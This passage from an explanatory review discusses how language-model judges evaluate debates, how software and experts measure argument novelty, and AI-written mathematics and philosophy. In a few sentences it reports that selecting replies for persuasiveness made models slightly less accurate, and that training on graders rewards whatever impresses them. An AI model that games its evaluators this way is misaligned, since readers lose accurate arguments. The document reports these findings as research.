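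Debates make the first of these harder to deal with. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the second of two positions in the prompt and, separately, the side that spoke last. Some of its verdicts also depended on the labels for the two sides.

A researcher can cancel a model judge's preference for the first or second position by having it judge each debate twice with the sides swapped, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). This works when both sides write at the same time. In an ordinary debate, the last speaker can answer everything said before, and swapping the finished speeches would put replies before the points they answer, so the sides have to debate again in the other order. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage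 points on a test with deliberately misleading answers.

The same paper found that length bias varies between judges. Llama and two other models preferred answers with added padding, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually chose the longer one, correctly. Gemini's written reasons often praised the density of DeepDebater's evidence, but a judge biased toward length might favor the same speeches because they are long. Claude reached a similar verdict, which is some evidence against this explanation if the version that judged those rounds also preferred shorter answers.

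A judge may also reward style more than substance. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between models and chose the main reason for each verdict from a list of six. It mostly chose clarity and coherence, though the list also included factuality and counterarguments. Three student volunteers each judged 50 debates and agreed with the automatic verdict 81.3% of the time, so perhaps people reward clarity too. But these debates were between two Llama 2 models of different sizes, which may be easier to judge than debates in which both sides write well.

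Long debates are also harder to judge because the judge has to remember which points each speaker answered. *Debatrix* (2024) therefore has the model work through a debate speech by speech and assess separate aspects of it. In *DebateBench* (2025), leading models of the time struggled to match human scores for 32 debates in the four-team British Parliamentary format.

### Whether the better case wins

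Winning a debate doesn't show that an argument is true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges pick the true side. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known science and technology, one true and one false. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker.

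The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Talking with a single copy of the model that argued for one answer did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Reading an opponent's replies therefore seems to help people, but more than two in five still chose the false statement after reading a case for the true one.

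Model judges were more accurate to begin with and gained less. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% correct to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had groups of model judges discuss the debates before deciding. When all the judges in a group were the same model, a lone judge or minority gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In groups that mixed different models, corrections were more common.

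## What makes an argument novel, and how software measures it

The people who rated Llama's debate speeches for originality could only report whether an argument was new to them. An argument can also be new in three other ways, and a program that detects one of these kinds of novelty may miss the others.

Suppose a language model writes this case for free buses: "Doctors often hesitate to report patients who are no longer fit to drive, because a patient without a licence may be stuck at home. Free buses would give those patients a way to get around. So doctors would report more unfit drivers, and the roads would be safer."

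An argument is new to a reader who has never encountered it, and historically new if nobody has ever made it. The philosopher Margaret Boden draws a similar distinction in *The Creative Mind* between psychological creativity, having an idea that is new to oneself, and historical creativity, having an idea that nobody has had before. Her first category concerns the thinker rather than the audience.

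An argument from a language model can be novel in two more ways. It can be unlike anything in the text the model was trained on, or it can be one the model rarely gives when someone asks the same question again.

An argument can be new in one of these ways and old in another. If its only earlier version appeared in a 1987 county newsletter that nobody has scanned, the argument is distant from the training data but historically old. An argument that nobody had made before, but that the model now gives in 60 answers out of 100, is historically new but common among the model's answers. Most readers would find either argument new.

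### Which part is new

An argument can be new in its premises, its reasoning, its combination of ideas or its application, depending on what earlier writers said. The argument that free buses would make roads safer has a new premise if a survey has only just found that doctors hesitate to report patients. If campaigners have long cited the doctors' hesitation and the patients' isolation, but just to show that free buses would be kind to patients, then only the inference to safer roads is new.

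The combination is new if medical journals have discussed the hesitation and transport planners have discussed fares, but nobody has put the two together. If someone has already made the same argument for free taxis, the model has applied an old argument to a new case.

People disagree about how much credit a new combination or application deserves. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) rates the novelty of research ideas on a five-point scale. An idea that combines known approaches in new ways, or applies them in a new context, gets a 3 ("somewhat novel"). To get a 4, it must introduce something absent from earlier work.

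In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) apply another of Boden's classifications to methods of getting research ideas from models. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas, exploratory creativity searches within an accepted way of thinking, and transformational creativity changes the way of thinking. They conclude that current methods tend to reach only the first two. That may be enough for public arguments, since a new combination of known facts could give readers a reason nobody had offered them before.

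### Overlap in wording

The simplest automatic measures compare sequences of words, called n-grams, where n is the number of words in each sequence. For two texts with sets of sequences A and B, the Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences in both texts divided by the number in either. Subtracting it from one gives a novelty score:

novelty = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A novelty score that compares two-word sequences can give a reworded old argument the highest possible score. "Free buses would help poor people get to work" has eight such sequences, and the paraphrase "Without fares, workers on low wages could reach their jobs" has nine. The two sentences share none of these 17 sequences, so the paraphrase scores 1 − 0/17 = 1, although it makes the same argument.

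Changing one word of the original gives "Free buses would help rich people get to work", a different point that an opponent might use. But the two sentences share six of their ten distinct sequences, so the score is only 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The measure therefore rates a restatement of the original argument as more novel than a different argument.

To estimate a text's distance from training data, researchers usually calculate what share of its sequences never appear in the training corpus. Nonsense scores high on this measure, so *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines the share of unseen sequences, o, with a model judge's quality rating, q, using the harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q). If both run from 0 to 1, a nonsensical text with o = 1 and q = 0.1 scores only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55. But a well-written paraphrase of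 an old argument could still get the maximum score, with o = 1 and q = 1.

### Distance in meaning from the training data

A measure that compares meanings should cope better with paraphrase. A neural network can turn a passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that resembles the lists for passages with similar meanings. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a generated text y as its distance from the nearest text in the training corpus C:

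novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ turns a text into its embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Because the formula takes the minimum, a text scores as old if it closely matches even one text in the corpus.

The calculation has three stages. First, a fast search finds the 100 corpus passages closest to the generated text. Second, a more precise model divides the text into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and finds the best match for each piece among those passages. The resulting similarity scores are hard to interpret alone because they also depend on the text's length and subject, so in the third stage the researchers put human writing from outside the corpus through the same process and divide the language model's scores by the median human score. For example, a similarity of 0.72 and a human median of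 0.60 give a calibrated score of 1.2. A score of 1 means the text is as close to the corpus as the median human text, and higher scores mean less novelty.

Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When the models continued human-written documents, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human text and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. Both families produced less novel text when they wrote without context.

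The researchers also tested the models on mathematics problems, factual questions and rewriting tasks, and kept only the answers that passed a correctness check. SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters scored as more novel than those with 1.7 billion. The difference was less clear for SmolLM. Larger models may stay closer to their training data because they memorise more of it.

This doesn't show that small models produce more original ideas. Before post-training, the smaller SmolLM2 model solved only 40 of the mathematics problems and the larger one solved 394, so the comparison largely involves different problems. The check also let through some doubtful answers. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. Before post-training, the larger SmolLM2 model's answer was that it isn't harmful, which scored 4.88. After post-training, its answer was that gum can block the digestive system,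 which scored 0.51, or highly novel. The researchers count both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that gum passes through. The second answer may be far from the training data partly because it is misleading.

Embeddings tend to reflect a passage's topic, so a case for free buses and a case against them may be close together. The method also needs the full training corpus, which the developers of leading models keep secret. Even a perfect measurement of distance from that corpus would not detect that an argument had already appeared somewhere outside it, such as in the newsletter from 1987.

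### Comparing features within a population of texts

*GENIE* (2026) replaces the single score with one for each feature of a text, and measures novelty against a population of texts that the user chooses. For stories, the features include plot, setting and perspective. A language model writes questions about each feature, such as where the story takes place. A second model finds the answers in every text and rates how different they are. A text's novelty on question q is its average difference from the population P:

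G(text, q) = (1/|P|) × Σ dissim(answer in text, answer in p), summed over all p in P

Each feature gets its own score, which is the average over its questions, so a story can be rated unusual in setting but ordinary in plot. Users can read the answers that led to each score.

In the main test, the researchers had a model change one feature of a story while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original, and also had it paraphrase stories without changing their content. A good measure's score should change after the first kind of edit but not after the second. They report the changes in score as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation.

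| Measure | Effect of changing the plot | Effect of paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Creativity Index (based on n-grams) | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| Compression ratio (repetition in wording) | 0.01 | 1.25 |

Of these four measures, only GENIE responded more to a new plot than to new wording. Cosine distance, the basis of the previous method, responded about twice as much to the paraphrase as to the new plot, although statistical tests still classed it as robust to paraphrasing.

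The researchers say they have not validated GENIE for argumentative essays. Someone could adapt it by asking what a text's main claim is, which harm its proposal is meant to prevent and why the proposal would work. But averaging would hide precedents. Suppose one text in a population of 100 makes the same argument as the new text, and the other 99 make completely different ones. The average difference is 0.99 out of 1, so an argument with a known precedent gets a nearly perfect score. The average measures how unusual an argument is, but checking whether it is new requires finding the closest match, as in the method of Davydov and colleagues.

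### Model judges of novelty

Researchers can also ask a language model whether an idea is new. Most tests of this method use research ideas, because peer reviewers have assessed thousands of them.

Schopf and Färber built a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed on novelty, and converted the reviewers' scores to the five-point scale. Seven models, including GPT-5, then received each test idea with the titles and abstracts of related work, and had to score its novelty and justify the score.

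None of the seven models correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, "not novel", though only 15 of the 277 test ideas belonged to it. The models also did badly overall. The main measure was macro-averaged F1, which combines how many of a category's ideas a model finds with how often it is right when it picks that category, then averages over the five categories. GPT-5 had the highest score, 17.2 out of 100. Picking categories at random would score about 18.5, given how many test ideas were in each.

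Macro-averaged F1 heavily penalizes models that avoid the ends of the scale, as these did. Average error in points is a fairer measure, but GPT-5's was 0.93, worse than the 0.86 (239/277) it would have got by answering 3 every time. The models' written justifications were much better. GPT-5's covered about 90% of the points about existing work in the justifications based on human reviews. So the models could describe what was old about an idea and still give it a middling score for novelty.

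The reviewers' scores are an imperfect standard for novelty because the conference asked reviewers to rate novelty and significance together. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) avoided this problem by taking labels from what reviewers of ICLR 2026 papers wrote about originality. The novel ideas came from highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel ones came from poorly rated papers with the opposite reviews, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced each idea in one attempt without access to the literature.

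Six models judged the ideas singly and in pairs, with several versions of the instructions. One version told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a machine-generated idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. When two verdicts on the same pair differ, at least one must be wrong, whether or not the reviewers were right.

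The effect varied between judges and between sets of ideas. On pairs of human-written ideas, the same change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. A test on human-written ideas alone would therefore have favored GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge, even though it was very unsteady on the machine-written ideas that such judges usually assess. Some of the lost accuracy may come from ties, which the researchers counted as errors.

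These judges had some success when they assessed ideas one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.5 out of 100 on human-written ideas with the standard instructions, and 88.9 when the less novel ideas were machine-written. It could therefore recognise many ideas as not novel, which the models in the earlier benchmark had failed to do. But its task was easier, with only two categories and examples from the extremes, and most new arguments are probably less clear-cut.

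Novelty depends on what came before, but retrieving earlier papers for the judge to read improved its accuracy by 16 points at most, and only for some models. The judge had no consistent rule for whether a new combination of existing ideas counts as novel. In one case, it had correctly rated an idea as novel because it combined two concepts. After reading papers that each described one of the concepts, it dismissed the same idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another case, it decided that an old idea was new because none of the retrieved papers contained all of it. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches. It scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with the simpler retrieval method, and cost ten times as much.

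Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared n-gram novelty, semantic distance and model judges with scientists' ratings of machine-written hypotheses. All of these methods were near chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated more novel. A model judge with web search was right 43% of the time, perhaps because it often gave both hypotheses the same score.

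A model trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% in biology and 64% in social science. That is a modest success, but in a separate collection of conference reviews, two human reviewers preferred the same paper only 61% of the time. The model also learned what scientists regard as novel, which may differ from what is historically new.

### Sameness across outputs

If many models give the same argument, at most one of them can have been first. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the models' replies to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

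Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disagree in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They analysed the replies in several ways, including by what each one compared time to, and the results contradicted the description of two clusters. They also object that the original study compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe do, whoever writes them. With a stricter comparison, much of the apparent sameness disappeared, but some remained. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

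Comparing people and models on the same task avoids much of this problem. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) compared essays by people who wrote alone with essays by people who had help from GPT-3 or from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had post-trained on human feedback. The researchers reduced each essay to about seven key points and measured how much wording those points shared with the points in other essays on the same topic. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4.

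How similar the outputs are may also depend on the kind of model. Bao and colleagues asked 26 models for hypotheses about the same scientific puzzles. Models that answer directly produced very similar hypotheses, while models that reason before answering produced more varied ones.

### Measures tested on arguments

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, developed a measure specifically for argumentative essays. A language model extracts the claims from each essay, and another program turns them into embeddings. The rarity of a claim c is one minus its average similarity to the five nearest claims in the collection:

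rarity(c) = 1 − (1/5) × Σ cos(c, c_j), for the five nearest claims c_1 to c_5

The researchers applied it to essays on car-free cities and the Electoral College, 1,375 by American school students and 1,000 by language models. The average rarity was 0.170 for the students' claims and 0.037 for the models' claims. But the students' essays scored 0.61 for coherence and logic, while the models' essays scored nearly 1. When the researchers multiplied an overall originality score by this quality score, the difference between students and models disappeared.

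The gap in rarity partly reflects how the researchers built the collection. It contained 500 machine-written essays on each topic from a handful of models, so the claims most similar to a model's claim probably came from essays by the same model. Students' informal wording may also have moved their claims further apart. The final scores also depended on which model extracted the claims and judged quality, as scores based on different models had an average correlation of only 0.465.

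An argument can also be rare among school essays without being historically new. One essay with a high originality score argued that life without cars is less stressful and gives people more exercise. Few other students may have said so, but urban planners have made both points for decades.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to matching arguments by meaning. The researchers collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and had five leading models write essays on the same questions. A model judge extracted each essay's main argument, then labelled whether each pair of arguments within a debate substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and the judge's labels matched each researcher's on 93% of them.

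An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculate the share of unique arguments that one would expect in a sample of m:

U_m = (1/N) × Σ (N−1−d_i choose m−1) / (N−1 choose m−1)

N is the number of arguments in the group, and d_i is the number of others that match argument i. If an argument has three matches in a group of ten, the probability that it looks unique in a sample of five is (6 choose 4)/(9 choose 4), or 15/126, about 12%.

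By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. For example, when asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop aiming for total sterility. Two of nine human writers made a similar argument, and others discussed religious purification and cultural differences.

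This comparison probably overstates the difference between the contributors and the models. The newspaper invited its contributors, and its editors presumably wanted them to disagree. A single argument represented each model's several attempts. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of the arguments were unique. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that prompting can make outputs more varied.

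The varied essays are also the most likely place to find new arguments. Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of their main arguments had no counterpart among the human essays. But the average debate had only about five human essays, and nobody checked whether the arguments had appeared in other writing. One unmatched argument, that an obsession with sterilisation isolates people from one another, has very likely been made before.

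Kim and colleagues also found a reason why rare arguments might not reach readers. They ran six automatic evaluators, of the kind developers use to train models or rank their answers, on essays with common and unique arguments. All six favoured the common ones, though one result for human essays was not statistically significant. The common arguments may simply have been better. But training a model with these evaluators would push it towards familiar arguments, and a researcher who uses them to pick the best of twenty drafts may throw away the most original one.

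### What a valid measure would need

None of these measures has been shown to detect whether an argument is historically new. N-gram overlap misses paraphrases, and the semantic-distance method and GENIE have been tested mainly on other kinds of writing. Inoshita et al. and Kim et al. tested arguments, but compared them only with small collections of essays on the same question.

A valid measure would need a large, dated collection of known arguments from books, speeches and campaign leaflets as well as web pages. It would have to separate each argument into premises, inferences and conclusion, and match these parts by meaning. It could then report which parts of a new argument had no precedent, and let users decide whether a new combination of known parts counts as novel. It should also report the closest match so that a person can check the result.

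Researchers could test such a measure without first agreeing on which arguments are novel. Sternlicht and colleagues describe a method by Liu and Zhai, who change the pool of earlier work and check whether the novelty score responds as it should. Adding a paper to the pool should make that paper score as old. The same test would work for arguments, and it would be harder if researchers added a paraphrase of the argument instead. They could also reverse a key premise, such as by changing poor people to rich people, to check that the measure treats the result as a different argument.

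The matching would have to be very accurate, because each new argument must be compared with many old ones. If a program wrongly matches one in 100 unrelated pairs, a new argument will have about ten false matches in a collection of 1,000. A person would have to reject all ten before calling the argument new.

Missed matches are harder to notice. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 arguments are historically new, and the search finds a precedent for 90% of the other 950. It misses 95, so 145 arguments have no match, and only 50 of those (34%) are new. If the search found 99% of precedents, about 84% of the unmatched arguments would be new. The rarer new arguments are, the more thorough the search has to be before the lack of a match is good evidence that an argument is new.

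## Experts' judgements of novelty in research and philosophy

Someone who has read a field's literature for twenty years can often recognise an old argument in new words, which a search program may miss. Experts are therefore the best readers to ask about historical novelty, although they can only report what is new to them. Most studies of their judgements concern research ideas, because researchers already review one another's work for originality.

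### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The team used a model to put all the ideas into one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the system had written them.

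The machine-written ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The machine-written ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), though the difference could be due to chance. The human writers were probably not at their best, since most thought of an idea on the spot for the study. Only about 200 of the system's 4,000 drafts on each topic were distinct.

A good score for a proposal doesn't show that the idea works. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and write a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. From proposal to paper, scores for the machine-written ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty. The machine-written ideas lost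 their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change what earlier researchers have published. Perhaps reviewers could more easily see how close an idea was to earlier work when they read the finished paper, or perhaps disappointing results made them less generous. In either case, the reviewers of the proposals seem to have based their novelty scores partly on how promising the ideas sounded. An argument for free buses is finished once someone has written it down, but it may similarly seem less novel after a well-informed opponent has answered it.

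Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents research the questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. An agent is a language model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The original authors knew the questions better than an outside reviewer would, though they may have favoured their own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

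*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) looks at an earlier stage, the choice of a research question. Two model judges compared questions from GPT-5.5 with questions based on human researchers' own work. On originality, GPT-5.5's questions won 38.4% of the comparisons, tied 44.3% and lost about 17%. But GPT-5.5 had five attempts each time, and only its best question on each quality counted. The model judges also often disagreed with experts. In one set of comparisons, two experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the model judges only 22% to 40% of the time.

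In a test described in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts read each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports and chose the better one, without knowing which method had produced it. Two experts who had read the same pair agreed 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. A model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. With only ten pairs, the interval for that figure runs from 54% to 80%, so the model may agree with experts no more often than they agree with each other.

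Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability r. Two experts then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 58% when r is 0.7. At that value, a majority of five experts would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single expert. Real experts share training and tastes, so their mistakes overlap and extra experts help less than this.

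### Proofs as arguments

A mathematical proof is also an argument, and a program can check whether it is valid. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes.

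Novelty is easier to judge in mathematics. When mathematicians agree that a problem is open, a correct solution is almost certainly new, unless someone already solved it in a paper those mathematicians have forgotten or never read. Its methods may still be old.

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) cites two mathematical results produced by AI systems. An OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can check that the multiplication method works by carrying it out with symbols in place of numbers, and can count its steps to see whether it improves on earlier methods.

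On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems, all from an unreleased model. The average result took about three hours of computing, according to company figures repeated in *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026). Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which other people can run. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

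Mathematicians will need far longer to check those results by hand. OpenAI had set up an independent advisory group after mathematicians raised concerns about an earlier result on the equations of fluid flow. The group called the October release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding". Calculating a success rate from the 337 successes would also require the number of problems the model tried.

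Even so, mathematics provides the best evidence that a machine can write an argument that is both valid and historically new. Such an argument may still not be persuasive. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thought the OpenAI manuscripts had a lot to teach, but found them so badly written that nobody could read them without help from AI. A mathematician may accept a theorem because Lean has verified the proof, without knowing why the theorem is true. Nobody can use Lean this way to persuade a voter who doubts that free buses are worth the money.

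### Why philosophy is harder to judge

Philosophers have no agreed list of important open questions, as Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out. Answering one therefore can't establish that a model has done something new. If a model produced an argument about free will, philosophers would disagree about whether the argument worked, whether it was new and whether the question had been worth asking.

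Some philosophical questions have answers that people can check. Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gives examples such as whether an argument is valid, or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgement. He expects future systems to answer these well. In October 2026, however, Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case in which an AI system had solved a philosophical problem.

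Strohmaier is optimistic about the technology. He accepts that models struggle to produce truly innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points, but he thinks limited inventiveness may be enough. The answer to a question in metaphysics can depend on work in the study of meaning, the theory of knowledge or physics, and few people can follow all of it. Agents could formalize published theories, bring in relevant claims from other debates and search for counterexamples, thousands at a time. Arguments found this way would probably be new combinations of ideas.

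AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* rejects the idea that foreseeable language models will, on their own, write philosophy good and novel enough to interest people. It suggests they would be better used to organise existing philosophical writing so that people can navigate it.

### An article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, the University of Hong Kong philosopher who submitted it, compares his part in the writing to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" whose PhD student is drafting a paper (*Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*).

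Goldstein supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest. The journal lists Goldstein as the author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements.

If the article's conclusion is new, the credit for it goes to Goldstein. Claude may deserve the credit for a new premise, inference or combination of known ideas, although Goldstein developed some of the arguments himself.

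The share of a text that a model wrote is a poor guide to how much of the novelty came from the model. Suppose a supervisor asks a model to argue that free buses would make roads safer, and the model supplies a new premise, that some doctors hesitate to report unfit drivers. If the supervisor had mentioned the doctors too, the model would have added little that was new, even if it had written every word.

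To work out Claude's share, a reader would need the prompts and drafts to trace who first proposed each step. OpenAI's advisory group similarly called for the release of all the prompts and the agents' chains of thought in mathematics, which are the intermediate steps that models write before they answer. Some cases would still be hard to judge with complete records. For example, Goldstein might have rejected four bad objections from Claude before it produced a good one, and choosing well among drafts is also a contribution.

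The article's publication is weaker evidence of its quality than acceptance by a journal usually is. Both Goldstein and the journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, described the article as an experiment, and an editor may accept an experiment partly to see what happens. Publication also does not measure persuasion, since an editor can publish an argument without believing its conclusion.

### The journal's ban

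Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the new policy, which Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared on X. According to the policy, academic journals have at least two functions: spreading new knowledge, and identifying talented researchers and giving them credentials. People have many other ways to share new knowledge, but few ways to earn such credentials.

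This reasoning would apply even if Claude's arguments were good and new. A journal could believe a model had written an excellent new argument and still refuse to print it, because a hiring committee would learn nothing about a person's ability from the publication. So the ban is not evidence that the experiment failed as philosophy.

*Ethics*, another leading journal in the field, won't consider submissions with an AI author or co-author either, because AI tools cannot take responsibility. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* shows that the journal's rules also cover individual arguments. An author who asks a model for objections to a thesis and presents them as their own commits plagiarism under these rules. Authors must disclose which tools they used and how.

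Loi's paper "The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy" (2025) describes a contradiction in academic publishing, where journals increasingly require authors to disclose help from AI, but authors lose reputation when they do, especially if the help was substantial. Authors therefore have a reason not to disclose the cases that would be most informative. Philosophers may already have published new arguments that a model generated, without anyone else knowing.

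Editors are still working out a common policy on the use of AI in research. The Marc Sanders Foundation is paying for a conference at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) lists the editors of *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* among those who have confirmed. Some journals have received so many machine-written submissions that even if a few contained good new arguments, referees would have little time to find them.

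### The AI Philosophy Competition

Goodsell and Thornley, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, are running a competition that should produce better records than ordinary publishing does. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The essays had to be primarily AI-generated, though the rules allowed some human guidance, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how each essay was made.

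The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Rachel Sterken. The top three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. Forethought Research is funding the competition, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

The organisers want to "gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. The methodology reports should help, because they can show whether a person supplied the thesis, as Goldstein did. But they depend on entrants being honest about their contribution, and an entrant who wants to win has some reason to play it down.

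Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* calls the judges good but notes that many work in fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. A winning essay in formal epistemology, which uses logic and probability to study belief, would be weak evidence about a model's ability to write on friendship or the value of art. The judges are also choosing among machine-written essays rather than comparing them blind with human ones. The best entry will win first prize even if none is good, so the judges' comments may be more informative than the ranking.

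A competition also picks its winner from many entries. Suppose 100 people enter three essays each, and each essay has a 1% chance of containing a good new argument. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, though a user who asked once would rarely get such an argument. A strong winning essay would show that a model can write one when a person guides it and chooses among its attempts, but not that models do so on request.

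One reader of the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly patch current flaws, which AI companies will probably fix anyway. If so, the methods will soon be out of date, but the essays might show a little early what later models can do without help.

### Training without an answer key

Developers can train a model on mathematics by having it attempt a problem many times, checking each answer automatically, and adjusting the model to make correct answers more likely. They can't do this for questions about free will, because no program can check the answers. Some people therefore expect models to improve more slowly at philosophy than at mathematics or coding.

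People could grade the essays instead, but training on their grades would reward whatever impresses the graders. Similarly, when researchers in the British persuasion experiments used predicted opinion change to choose among open models' replies, the models became more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attempt to reward moral arguments without human judges or answer keys. A small model from Google's Gemma family graded its own arguments. For each question, it wrote eight answers in the role of a philosophical scholar, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders to counteract position bias, making 56 judgements. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The answers the model preferred overall earned the reward.

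Judging in both orders detects a model that favours whichever argument comes first, but not one that consistently prefers the worse argument. According to the paper's full title, the training made models "decisive but pliable". The judge also used Wachsmuth and colleagues' 15 dimensions, which leave out originality, so the model had no direct incentive to look for new arguments.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting the research organisation Forethought, argues that the lack of an answer key need not prevent AI from doing philosophy. People know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with a false appearance of age. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical knowledge, but they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence. Models might too, and developers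 can also train them for it deliberately.

The blogger's main proposal depends on the claim that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Most philosophers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good, though few could match him. Human philosophers could therefore grade models on their reasoning rather than their conclusions until some models were better than most philosophers. Those models would then grade the next generation, and so on, in what the blogger calls an escalating ladder.

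There is some evidence that models are getting better at judging philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested this ability and found that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. This improvement wasn't guaranteed, because training a model to please its users or avoid controversy might have made it a worse critic.

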